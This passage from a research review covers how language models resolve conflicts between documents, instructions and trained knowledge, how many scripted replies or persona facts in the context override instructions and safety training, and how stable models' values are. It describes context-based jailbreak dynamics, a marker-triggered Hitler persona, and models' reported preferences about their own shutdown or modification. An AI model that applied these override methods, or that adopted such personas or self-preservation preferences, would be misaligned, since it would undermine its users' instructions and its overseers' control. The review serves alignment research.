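Under Jeripity Venkata's account, how well the model knows a fact should also matter little when it sees only one document. Most of the models in the table fit this prediction, but Llama 4 Maverick followed the lone sentence on 94.7% of the least-known third of facts and 72.0% of the best-known third. Some of the invented claims were absurd, such as one that an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE was the father of the American politician Rand Paul, but these account for a minority of the cases where Llama rejected the sentence. Most of its rejections were on questions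 it had answered correctly without a document.

Other studies with a single document also found that a model's prior knowledge affects whether it follows the document. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou) tested six models from 2024 on 1,294 questions on topics such as drug doses and sports records, and altered the answer in the document by varying amounts. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. The models followed it less often when the altered value was further from the truth, and when they had given their original answer a higher probability. Because the document's plausibility and the model's confidence both matter with a single document, the boundary between the first two situations is less sharp than Jeripity Venkata's account suggests.

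### Telling the model which source to trust

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on instructions. Lai and Huang wrote true and false news-style passages for 3,629 questions about dated events, and first asked each model every question without a passage. In the basic prompt, they told the model that the passage might be wrong and to give the answer it believed correct. On events from before the models' training ended, OpenAI's o4-mini adopted 33.9% of the false answers, GPT-5.1 adopted 42.7%, and the other three models, all from 2024 or 2025, adopted about 80%.

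They then tried a prompt telling the model to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but also to use it as the main basis for its decision. Despite the check, adoption of false answers rose in all five models, to 87.0% in o4-mini. One question was whom Joe Biden had nominated to lead the US health department in December 2020, and the passage falsely named Julian Castro. With the basic prompt, o4-mini answered correctly, but with the checking prompt it answered "Julian Castro".

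Giving the passage priority seems to cause most of the problem. On 902 questions about recent events, a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check raised o4-mini's adoption of false answers from 82.3% to 97.3%. A prompt that also asked for a check lowered the rate only to 95.6%. The prompts differed in other wording too, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of either instruction.

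A different prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to prioritize its own knowledge. On the older events, GPT-5.1 recovered 98.9% of the correct answers it had lost under the checking prompt. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than one percentage point in every model. A prompt can therefore help a model resist false documents without making it ignore true ones, at least on facts it could have learned in training. On the recent events, where the models rarely knew the answer, o4-mini still adopted 75.2% of the false answers.

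However, telling a model to rely on its trained knowledge doesn't always work. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, gave GPT-5.2 this instruction and a passage. The model chose its trained answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, but only 33.7% of the time when a plausible passage contradicted it. It chose its trained answer 71.8% of the time when the contradicting passage was implausible.

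This effect is much weaker than the one Jeripity Venkata found in GPT-5.5, and several differences could explain why. Sun and colleagues used full passages from question sets where more than one answer was defensible, so the contrary answer had real support, whereas Jeripity Venkata used one unsupported sentence and warned of errors. The two studies also tested different models. Still, GPT-5.2's result means that coherence can matter even after the prompt has assigned a source.

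A model's trained knowledge can also affect its answers when the prompt tells it not to use that knowledge. When told to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower if the passage made an implausible claim than if it matched what the model had learned. Sun and colleagues saw a related problem when they used GPT-4o to grade answers against a reference. For the question of whether a toothache can be treated at home, the reference answer was "Yes". The graded answer agreed, but repeated dangerous advice from the document, including applying motor oil to the tooth. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because of that advice, although its task was only to compare the answer with the reference.

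### Attention heads that favour memory or context

Researchers study how a model settles a conflict by altering its internal computations and checking whether its answer changes. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) did this with prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" It used only questions that the model could answer correctly without the false statement.

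They mostly analyzed GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model from 2019. They disabled parts of each layer in turn and measured the effect on the answer's probability. The results suggest that the model answers in three steps. Early layers add information to the representations of the words, such as facts associated with "France". Middle layers then carry the content of the question to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. Later layers bring in a candidate answer.

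The conflict arises in this final step. When the model was going to answer "Paris", blocking the last token's attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, while blocking its attention to "France" in the false statement made "Paris" less likely. So the model was copying "Rome" from the text and also using "France" to retrieve "Paris".

Each layer's attention runs several operations in parallel, called heads, and GPT-2 XL has 1,200 of them. Jin and colleagues scored each head by how strongly its output affected the trained answer compared with the answer in the context. Some heads in late layers, which they called memory heads, mainly supported the trained answer, while others, which they called context heads, mainly supported the answer in the context.

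They then switched off selected heads, without retraining, in eight models with up to 13 billion parameters. Switching off context heads raised the average use of trained answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Switching off memory heads raised the use of answers from the context from 50.3% to 88.8%. Nothing else in the model or the prompt changed, so this is causal evidence that the heads help determine the answer.

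Fouilhé and colleagues cite 2025 work by Gaotang Li and colleagues, who found that memory and context heads can exchange roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. So a head doesn't necessarily have a fixed job, and turning it off may push the answer in different directions on different prompts.

When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 one passage supporting the trained answer and one against it, the model kept the trained answer 65.4% of the time, far more than when all the evidence was against it. Another experiment by Jin and colleagues may help explain why. They gave GPT-2 XL a similar pair of statements, and it chose the trained answer 97.6% of the time, now copying it from the supporting statement instead of retrieving it from its weights. Models may therefore copy from whichever document agrees with their weights, though nobody has shown that GPT-4 does this.

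### One direction that controls the choice

Memory heads and context heads supply competing answers, and something must determine which one the model gives. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for a single signal that does this. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts that contained a false statement, a question and an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in the instruction.

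Minder and colleagues ran both prompts of a pair and copied the attention outputs at the last token from one run into the other. Copying them in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer, but the answer from the context became likely only after layer 24. They inferred that the earlier layers encode which source to use, and that later layers use this information to retrieve the answer.

Next they searched for the decision in the hidden state after layer 16. One can treat a hidden state as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They looked for one direction in that space, written u and of length one, and changed the hidden state h as follows:

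h_new = h − (u · h)u + c · u

u · h measures how far h extends along the direction u. The formula replaces this part of h with a chosen value c and leaves the rest unchanged. To find u, the researchers kept the model's weights fixed and copied only the part of h along u from one prompt in a pair to the other. They adjusted u until the model, given the second prompt, produced the answer that matched the first prompt's instruction.

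With u fixed, they deleted the instruction from the prompt and set c themselves. A value of 6 made the model answer from the context, and a value of −6 made it answer from its training. They counted a question as correct only if both settings produced the right answer. By this measure, the fine-tuned model scored 83%, compared with 95% with the written instruction and no intervention. A change along one direction in one layer therefore replaced most of the instruction's effect.

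The direction also worked in some related models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had not been fine-tuned on the task, it gave 73%, well above what written instructions achieved. It worked even better in the base model when the prompt contained ten examples of the task. Without examples, the base model scored zero because it had not learned to do this kind of task. The direction was fairly ineffective in a base model that had been fine-tuned separately, perhaps because that model's weights had moved further from those of the model in which the researchers found the direction.

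Minder and colleagues repeated the search in Google's Gemma-2 9B and Mistral's 7B model. They found a separate direction of this kind for each family, and each direction worked in the other versions in that family. This doesn't mean that Llama's direction would work in Gemma.

These interventions show that changing the value along u can cause a model to switch sources. There is also evidence that models use this direction when no one intervenes. Across the versions of Llama, those that followed the written instructions better also had values along u that differed more clearly between the two instructions, with a correlation of 0.908. The interventions worked best when the model could copy its answer directly from the context, and less well when the context changed only one step of a calculation and the model had to work out the rest.

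### Measuring reliance on context from hidden states

An external control doesn't show a user how much a model is relying on a document in ordinary use. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (October 2026), Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues proposed a way to estimate this from hidden states. They studied what they call the dark space, a set of directions that have almost no direct effect on next-token probabilities. It makes up 5% of the directions in the hidden state, or 205 in the models they examined most closely.

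To test what the dark space does, the researchers shuffled this part of the hidden states between tokens in four consecutive layers. When prompts included passages that contradicted trained facts, the share of questions on which Qwen3-8B preferred the passage's answer fell from 88% to 22% on one set and from 98% to 54% on another. Its accuracy on factual questions without a passage hardly changed. As a control, they shuffled another part of the hidden states, chosen to do similar damage to ordinary text prediction, and this affected the use of passages much less.

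The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the same two figures fell from 83% to 65% and from 96% to 92%. Strengthening the dark component made both models use the passage more, and weakening it had the opposite effect. In Llama, however, strengthening the component too far reversed the gain.

Kuleshova and colleagues turned this into a measure by dividing the length of the dark component by the length of the whole hidden state. A larger ratio indicates more reliance on the context. They combined this ratio with an existing measure of reliance on trained knowledge to detect statements that a source document doesn't support. On one set of long answers, the combined detector beat every other method they compared on each of three models. It needs only a single run of the model, but it requires access to the hidden states, which outside users of proprietary models don't have.

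One result suggests that the dark space does something different from Minder and colleagues' direction, which could select the trained answer. When Kuleshova and colleagues disrupted the dark space, the trained answer and an unrelated wrong answer both became more likely, by almost the same amount. The disruption seems to have stopped the model from using the passage without making it favor the trained answer in particular. A model may therefore need one process to read a document and another to determine whether to follow it. These experiments don't trace how a fluent passage or a well-known fact changes either process, so they can't yet explain why a model follows one false document but not another.

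## How many examples does it take to override an instruction or a persona?

Earlier turns in a conversation can contradict the user's instructions, much as a document can contradict what the model learned in training. Researchers can study this by writing a conversation in which the assistant has already ignored an instruction several times, then having the model write the next turn.

### Instructions against scripted replies

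Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, ran this experiment on 13 models. Each conversation opened with the user instructing the model to answer every question in a particular way, for example with the word "USA". N questions followed, with scripted assistant replies that fit a different pattern, for example "EU" every time. The model answered the last question itself. They used twelve values of N from 1 to 50, with 35 sets of questions for each, and counted how often the model followed the instruction instead of the pattern.

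Five of the instructions required a fixed word or sentence. Eight others set a task with a different answer each time. For example, one instruction was to translate every question into Russian, while the scripted replies translated into French. Another was to write code in JavaScript, while the replies used Python. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the instruction, averaged over all values of N, for eight of the models.

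| Model | Fixed answer | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 99 | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 89 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 49 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 41 | 62 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 13 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 2 | 19 |
| Hermes-4 70B (Nous Research) | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | 1 | 32 |

These averages combine short and long conversations, and most models switched from following the instruction to following the pattern as conversations got longer. With fixed-answer instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction 50% of the time or less after 16 scripted contrary replies, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so after one. Llama 3.3 still followed fixed-answer instructions 95% of the time after 50 such replies, but on tasks it fell to 50% or lower after 22.

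General ability doesn't explain the differences between models. How often they followed the fixed-answer instructions did not correlate significantly with their scores on a test of graduate-level science or on a benchmark of instruction following. Post-training made some difference in OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers released versions from three stages of post-training. The version trained only on example responses followed 4% of each kind of instruction. Further training on pairs of better and worse responses raised this to 11% for fixed answers and 22% for tasks, and a final stage of reinforcement learning did not raise either rate further.

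The models were also bad at predicting what they would do. Just before the last question, Camassa and Shiller asked each model whether it would follow the instruction or the pattern. Llama 3.3 predicted in 14% of trials that it would follow the instruction, but it did so in 93%. Asking for a prediction changed the behaviour of some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 41% of the fixed-answer instructions without the extra question and 14% with it.

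### When training takes a side

Four of the fixed-answer instructions formed two opposite pairs. In one conversation, the user asked for "I love being helpful" but the scripted replies were "I hate being helpful", and another conversation swapped the two sentences. The second pair did the same with "The earth is round" and "The earth is flat".

Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions that fit its trained values and knowledge 87% of the time, and those that opposed them 6% of the time. The rate for the neutral instruction to answer "USA" was about 60%, inferred from the model's overall average. The scripted replies were equally repetitive in all three cases, so the differences must come from training. When the user asked for "I hate being helpful", the model's training and the scripted replies both favoured the opposite sentence, and the model rarely followed the instruction. When the scripted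 replies said "I hate being helpful", its training supported the instruction, and the model usually followed it.

This is evidence that a trained disposition can resist contrary examples, but few models showed such strong resistance. The gap was 28 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22 in GPT-5.2 and no more than 11 in the other ten. Opus's gap shrank to one point when it had to express a liking or dislike of being helpful in longer answers. In that setting, Kimi K2 followed the instruction that opposed its training far more often than the one that agreed with it.

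### Varied replies and reasoning

Eleven of the 13 models did better on tasks than on fixed answers. Unlike a fixed answer, a task requires the model to read the question and give varied replies. To separate these two differences, Camassa and Shiller tested additional instructions on three models. One was to label each question "science" or "humanities", which requires reading but produces one-word replies. Two others were to ignore the question and write a few sentences about a random animal or a random geography topic.

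Google's Gemma-3 27B followed the labelling instruction 20% of the time and the random-facts instructions about 41% of the time. GPT-5.2 followed the labelling instruction 17% of the time and the random-facts instructions 79% and 94% of the time. Camassa and Shiller conclude that models follow an instruction more reliably when it calls for varied output, whether or not it also requires engaging with the question. They suggest that the model's attention heads can easily copy a one-word reply from earlier turns, while varied text has no single word to copy.

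Llama 3.3 doesn't fit this conclusion. It followed the fixed "USA" instruction 99% of the time but the random-facts instructions only 51% and 73% of the time. Llama 3.1 also did worse on tasks than on fixed answers. Varied output helped most of the models, but not these two, which were the best at resisting plain repetition.

Reasoning before answering helped both models that Camassa and Shiller tested with and without it. GPT-5.2 rose from 17% to 64% on fixed answers and from 57% to 92% on tasks. Hermes-4 rose from 2% to 68% and from 4% to 60%. (The paper's main table puts GPT-5.2 without reasoning at 10% on fixed answers. The 17% comes from the table that compares the two versions directly.)

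Hermes-4's written reasoning shows some of the ways it still failed. In one case, after 43 French translations, it concluded that the user had probably asked for Russian by mistake. In another, it decided that it must have been programmed to avoid negative statements, because the assistant kept saying it loved being helpful. In a third, it worked out that the earlier replies were wrong and that it should say "USA", but then answered "EU".

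The first of these conclusions is defensible, because the user in the script never objects to the French replies, and a human assistant might also start to wonder which language the user wanted. Some of the replies that the experiment counts as failures may therefore reflect a sensible reading of an odd conversation. Camassa and Shiller partly tested this by telling six models that the earlier replies were scripted and that the instruction still applied. Five then followed the "USA" instruction more often, and Gemma-3 12B rose from 14% to 54%. Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%. Camassa and Shiller think this fall is probably noise, because they ran only 15 trials at each length, but it seems too large to be noise.

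### Why behaviour can change suddenly

A model may follow an instruction for many turns and then abandon it within the next few. One explanation treats the examples as evidence about which behaviour the context calls for. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, which has a simple form when written with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

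The prior odds are the probability of a persona divided by the probability of the alternative, before any examples. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the examples under the persona divided by their probability under the alternative. If the examples are independent, this ratio is the product of the ratios for the individual examples.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior odds of a rude persona are 1 to 1,000, and that each rude reply in the context is twice as likely to come from a rude assistant as from a polite one. After n rude replies, the odds are 2ⁿ to 1,000.

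| Rude replies in the context | Odds of the rude persona | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 to 1,000 | 3% |
| 8 | 256 to 1,000 | 20% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1,000 | 51% |
| 12 | 4,096 to 1,000 | 80% |
| 15 | 32,768 to 1,000 | 97% |

Each reply doubles the odds of the rude persona, so each provides equal evidence. But the first five replies raise its probability by only 3 percentage points, while replies nine through twelve raise it by 60. Someone who tested this model with five examples would see almost no change and might wrongly conclude that fifteen would be safe too. If training made the rude persona a thousand times less likely at the start, it would still reach even odds after twenty examples instead of ten.

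### Fitting the curve to real models

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, a paper first released in November 2025, tested whether real models behave like this. They used this formula for the logarithm of the posterior odds:

log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples, b is the logarithm of the prior odds, and γ measures how much evidence the examples provide. α, which is between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later examples, because earlier work found that a model's predictions improve more and more slowly as the context grows. The term a·m describes an intervention on the model's hidden states and is zero without one. The invented case above has b = −ln 1,000, γ = ln 2 and α = 0. If α were 0.3, the odds would become even at about 27 examples instead of ten.

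In their main experiments, Bigelow and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five personas that post-training normally suppresses: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question presented a statement and asked whether it was something the model would say. The context contained up to 128 such questions with answers that matched the persona, and the researchers measured the probability that the model's next answer would match too.

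They also steered the model by adding a vector to its hidden states while it ran. The vector was the average of the hidden states for answers that matched the persona, minus the average for answers that didn't. Adding it moved the whole curve to the left, so that the persona took over after fewer examples, and subtracting it moved the curve to the right. In the formula, m is the strength of the steering, which changes the prior odds, while the examples supply the evidence. In the invented case, steering that multiplied the prior odds by eight would make them 1 to 125, and seven rude replies would have the same effect as ten without steering.

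The formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and 0.97 for the number of examples at which the persona became more likely than not. It did about as well on similar-sized models from Alibaba and Google, where the lowest correlation for this crossover point was 0.91. The formula also fitted Llama-3.1-70B, but that model took on the personas after only a few examples, so the larger model was not harder to change. The formula also worked for flipped labels on financial news, where Llama-3.1-8B needed substantially more examples than it did for the personas. This is consistent with Krishna Kumar's finding that eight flipped demonstrations were not enough to reverse the labels in that model.

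These correlations show only that Bigelow and colleagues could predict the model's behaviour at some steering strengths after fitting a, b, γ and α to its behaviour at others. They did not predict the crossover point for a persona the model had never been tested on, which a developer would want to know before releasing a model. They also fitted averages over many random sets of examples, so a single conversation may switch earlier or later. Beyond a certain steering strength, the model's answers approached an even split between yes and no, even with many examples in the context. In one small Microsoft model, steering had no clear effect.

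Camassa and Shiller did not use this formula, but it is one way to interpret their results. The instruction and the model's training would set the prior odds, and each scripted reply would lower them. Claude Opus 4.6 would then start with much better odds for "I love being helpful" than for the opposite. The formula fits other results less well. A French translation violates an instruction to use Russian as plainly as "EU" violates an instruction to say "USA", so the formula doesn't explain why varied replies should carry less weight. And when Hermes-4 reasoned its way to "USA" and then answered "EU", it does not seem to have been acting on a single estimate of which behaviour was right.

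A good fit also doesn't show what the model computes. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) applies a similar formula to a task in which the model must learn a hidden structure from its context, and contrasts two ways the model could do so. It could accumulate evidence about the structure, as the Bayesian account supposes, or copy patterns from recent tokens.

### From a few facts to a whole persona

In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, the examples and the test questions had the same form. A more surprising change starts from examples about harmless details and extends to everything else. In *In-Context Learning Alone Can Induce Weird Generalization* (February 2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B question-and-answer pairs about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace in Austria near the German border. The pairs contained no political or moral opinions, and no single pair identified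 him. Earlier researchers had produced a similar effect by fine-tuning.

With about six facts in the context, the model gave Hitler's details half the time when asked for its name, parents, and place and year of birth. This share rose with the number of facts, following the S-shaped curve of Bigelow and colleagues' formula. The model's answers to unrelated questions changed at the same time. On five open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, a score for acceptable values fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, many of which gave little opportunity to express the persona, the score fell from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 took on the identity almost as readily, but its answers to the open questions worsened much less.

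Berczi and colleagues also made the persona depend on a formatting marker. Their context mixed facts about Hitler, which carried the marker, with replies from an ordinary AI assistant, which didn't. Llama then answered as Hitler when a new question carried the marker and stayed closer to the usual assistant when it didn't. Moving the marker to the ordinary replies reversed the pattern, so the marker determined which persona appeared. A few dozen lines of context can therefore give a model two personas and a rule for choosing between them.

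The method doesn't work with every set of facts. Fine-tuning on lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and old bird names had changed models' personas, but putting up to 90 such examples in the context had practically no effect. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the examples must point to a character that was already well represented in the training text.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black found further support for this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (June 2026). They repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B with 15 personas from history, including Charles Darwin, Ada Lovelace and some invented types such as a Victorian spiritualist. With 6 facts, the model identified as the persona 10% of the time on average, so the six facts that sufficed for Hitler are not typical. With 32 facts, it did so 50% of the time. That average combines rates of 80% to 100% for the more famous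 characters with zero for the more obscure ones. A system prompt that described the character directly worked every time.

Sturgeon and colleagues then tested whether the persona changes what the model represents as true. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements using the model's hidden states, and applied it to claims the historical person would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that light travels through an ether. When the persona came from context alone, these claims still scored close to other false statements on the same topics, although slightly nearer to the true ones. The probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds, so this result needs support from behavioural evidence.

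Sturgeon and colleagues wrote one of the persona's outdated claims into the model's own reply, then told the model that many experts disagreed and asked whether it was sure. Models fine-tuned on the persona defended only 14% of the claims, and models given the persona through context backed down even more often. The model often withdrew the claim while still speaking in character. Context can therefore change who the model speaks as, across many topics, without giving it beliefs it will defend against a simple challenge.

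### Can enough context bring out any behaviour?

If each example multiplies the odds by a fixed factor greater than one, then any prior odds above zero become favourable eventually. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a theorem. They write the probability that a model gives to a text as a mixture of two components:

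P(text) = α·P₋(text) + (1 − α)·P₊(text)

P₋ is a badly behaved source of text, P₊ is a well behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad source before any prompt. (This α has nothing to do with the one in Bigelow and colleagues' formula.) Wolf and colleagues assume that a function scores the behaviour in every sentence from −1 to +1. They then make three further assumptions:

- The weight α is greater than zero.
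- The bad source has an average score of γ or lower, where γ is negative, and no prompt can raise it above that.
- The two sources remain distinguishable. In text from the bad source, each new sentence adds on average more than β to the logarithm of the odds in favour of that source, however long the text already is.

Under these assumptions, for any small number ε there is a prompt that pushes the model's average score below γ + ε, and it needs only this many sentences:

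(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

With the earlier invented numbers, α is about 1/1,000 and β is ln 2, so it takes about 15 sentences to get within 0.1 of the bad source's score. Making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only ten more sentences, because α appears inside a logarithm.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common safeguards. An opening prompt that encourages good behaviour helps, but the text needed to undo it grows only in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's good replies become part of the context and count as evidence for the good source, so the user needs more text than in a single prompt. If a developer generates several replies and keeps the best one, the required length grows with the logarithm of the number of replies.

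The theorem's most demanding condition is that the model must contain a whole source of text that has a fixed weight and continues to behave badly after every prompt. People often leave this out and summarise the theorem as saying that a prompt can bring out any behaviour with a non-zero probability. Almost any behaviour meets that weaker condition, because ordinary language models give every possible token some probability.

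This is a strong assumption, because the equation implies that the model gives any text at least α times the probability that P₋ gives it. Suppose a model always kept a fair chance of breaking off and refusing, however many bad sentences came before. As a run of bad sentences grew longer, its probability under the model would shrink relative to its probability under P₋, until the ratio fell below α. Such a model can't contain a component of this kind, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Whether training can produce such a model is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

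Wolf and colleagues found the predicted pattern in Llama 2 13B chat, an assistant model from 2023. They studied agreeableness and attitudes to immigration. For agreeableness, they estimated that the model would switch after about three sentences, and it did. An encouraging opening prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. They could not extract the model's real components, so they used a separately fine-tuned model in place of P₋. Other researchers have found that long series of examples can also weaken safety training.

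### The same text as an example or as evidence

The theorem concerns text chosen to favour the bad source. Harmful text in general does not always move a model towards harmful behaviour, even when there is a lot of it. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tested this with sets of eight answers that gave reckless advice about money or extreme sports. The same answers appeared either as an assistant's earlier replies or as excerpts from documents. The model then answered 64 questions, most of them on other subjects.

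With documents, less than 1% of the answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were misaligned. With demonstrations, the share was 30.0 percentage points higher for the financial advice and 31.6 points higher for the sports advice. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis on 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, medicine or crime. With the financial advice, 28.6% of the answers were misaligned after demonstrations and 1.1% after documents. Another model scored the answers, and human raters who didn't know which condition each answer came from confirmed the difference.

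Further tests showed that the question-and-answer format did not cause the effect. The same pairs had no effect when they were labelled as bad examples or as cases involving other people. But when the prompt included an instruction to continue in the manner of the documents, about half of the model's answers to the unrelated questions were misaligned. The same instruction with safe documents of equal length produced no misaligned answers. The effect therefore required both harmful content and a reason for the model to imitate it.

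The Bayesian account can explain this difference. A reckless reply from the assistant is much more probable if the assistant is a reckless character, so it is strong evidence for that persona. A reckless passage in a document is about equally probable whatever the assistant is like, so its likelihood ratio is close to one and even many such passages barely change the odds. This is an interpretation after the fact, since Liu and colleagues did not measure likelihood ratios.

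Other results from the same study count against the simple formula, in which more examples of the same kind always raise the odds. In Gemini, the difference for the financial advice was largest with two to eight examples and shrank in longer contexts, as the model refused more often. This may be because a long run of reckless advice also becomes evidence that something is wrong with the conversation, which a formula with only two alternatives can't represent.

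The effect also depended on the model. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between demonstrations and documents. Some smaller open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent difference even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent. These models may assign the reckless persona very low prior odds, or they may keep breaking off in a way the theorem's assumptions exclude. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

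In some models, the effect depended on who appeared to have written the text. Liu and colleagues placed harmful answers either in earlier assistant turns or in a software tool's output, and told the model to continue in the same way. Gemini followed the harmful examples in both cases. Grok 4.1, from xAI, gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time after assistant turns with financial advice, but less than 2% after tool output.

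Warning the model that the text was untrusted had an even larger effect. Liu and colleagues wrote user messages that got misaligned answers from Gemini 40% to 56% of the time. They then left those messages unchanged and added a system message labeling the enclosed material as untrusted evidence. In each of the four versions of the test, none of the 105 answers was misaligned. They did not try messages designed to get around the warning, or attempts spread over several turns.

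## Do values and character stay the same across settings and long conversations?

Most people give a model ordinary work, such as drafting an article or fixing a program, without trying to change its values or manner. Both may change anyway, because the task and the growing conversation are part of the model's context.

### The same choice in five settings

To measure what a model prefers, researchers ask it to choose between two outcomes and repeat this for many pairs. Mazeika and colleagues did so with 23 models and about 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They fitted the choices with a Thurstonian model, a statistical model that gives each outcome a utility μ and a spread σ:

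P(A chosen over B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so equal utilities predict an even split, and a large gap predicts that the model will nearly always choose the outcome with the higher utility. The choices were highly consistent, more so in larger models, and rewording or translating the questions changed them little. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow. They also used the utilities to calculate exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another.

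In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task around a question rather than its wording. They placed each choice within one of four writing tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a personal video) and had the model reason briefly within the task before choosing. They then compared the results with those from asking the question on its own. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

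Trhlik and colleagues asked five models, in different settings, which of two countries had more of some trait, such as "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, they compared every pair of settings and tested whether the choices differed significantly. The choices differed significantly in 37% of these comparisons, ranging from 15 of 60 in Llama-3.1-8B to 33 of 60 in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The figure for Llama-3.3-70B was also 37%, compared with 10% when they reworded the prompt and 5%, about what chance would produce, when they changed the temperature. All five models leaned more towards countries of the Global South in the video script, and more towards the Global North when the question stood alone.

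The other experiment used 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented in different regions, sums of money, animals saved, nuclear war, and the shutdown or modification of the model itself. The overall order hardly changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but about 61% of the outcomes moved significantly in rank between at least two settings. Outcomes involving animals, human lives and the model's own preservation moved most, and world events moved least. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing AI self-modification ranked above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, for two regions when it was the video script, and for none in the other settings.

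Exchange rates were even less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, while any two settings typically differed by a factor of about 1.55. Because the rate is one utility divided by another, it can also swing widely when the divisor is close to zero, which may account for some of the largest changes. Even so, no single rate describes how one of these models trades money for lives across settings.

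What has changed inside the model is less clear. A writer who picks a different country for a Reddit post than for a newspaper may just be thinking of the readers. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. They also found that the question on its own was not a neutral baseline, since only the Reddit setting gave more divergent results. Asking the question alone is therefore one more setting, and there is no special reason to treat the model's answers there as what it "really" prefers.

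### Coherence within one setting

Trhlik and colleagues describe a model's preferences as a family of stances, one for each context, but each stance might still be coherent on its own. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested coherence while keeping the task the same. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote a seven-step ladder for each, in which one valuable feature gets steadily stronger. An invented example is a ladder about press freedom that runs from newspapers that need permission for every article to newspapers that can publish any criticism of the government.

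The model then chose between each step and 30 unrelated outcomes. If p₁ to p₇ are the rates at which it chose the seven steps over one of those outcomes, a coherent model should satisfy

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

A model that chooses the fourth step on a ladder over a cash prize should also choose the fifth step over the same prize. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the series of choices were consistent in this way. The lowest score was 10.1%, for the base version of GLM-4.5, and the highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The models picked the better of two steps on the same ladder about 97% of the time, so misunderstanding the ladders can't explain the failures.

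The test is harsh because a single small dip fails the whole series. Most series did rise overall, and the step number helped to predict choices the researchers had held back. But the test also passes a model that always rejects a ladder's outcome, however good the outcome gets, because that model's results never fall. Claude Opus 4.6's average results were notably flat, so part of its high score may come from choices the ladders didn't affect.

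The results also count against the claim that coherence grows with model size. The table shows the percentage of series that passed in three sizes of GPT-5.4.

| Version | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3 | 58.6 |

Mini did best in both columns, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models to imitate large ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. Reasoning helped every version of GPT-5.4, but it lowered the score of the post-trained GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%. Coherence was highest for questions about life and species and lowest for religion and personal freedom, about which the training text contains more disagreement.

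These two studies are consistent with part of Mazeika and colleagues' claim. Models have broad preferences that carry over between settings and predict new choices. But the evidence doesn't support precise utilities that hold in every setting. Models' choices also contradict each other within a single setting, so even a separate set of utilities for each setting wouldn't fully describe them.

### Is there a core of values in the weights?

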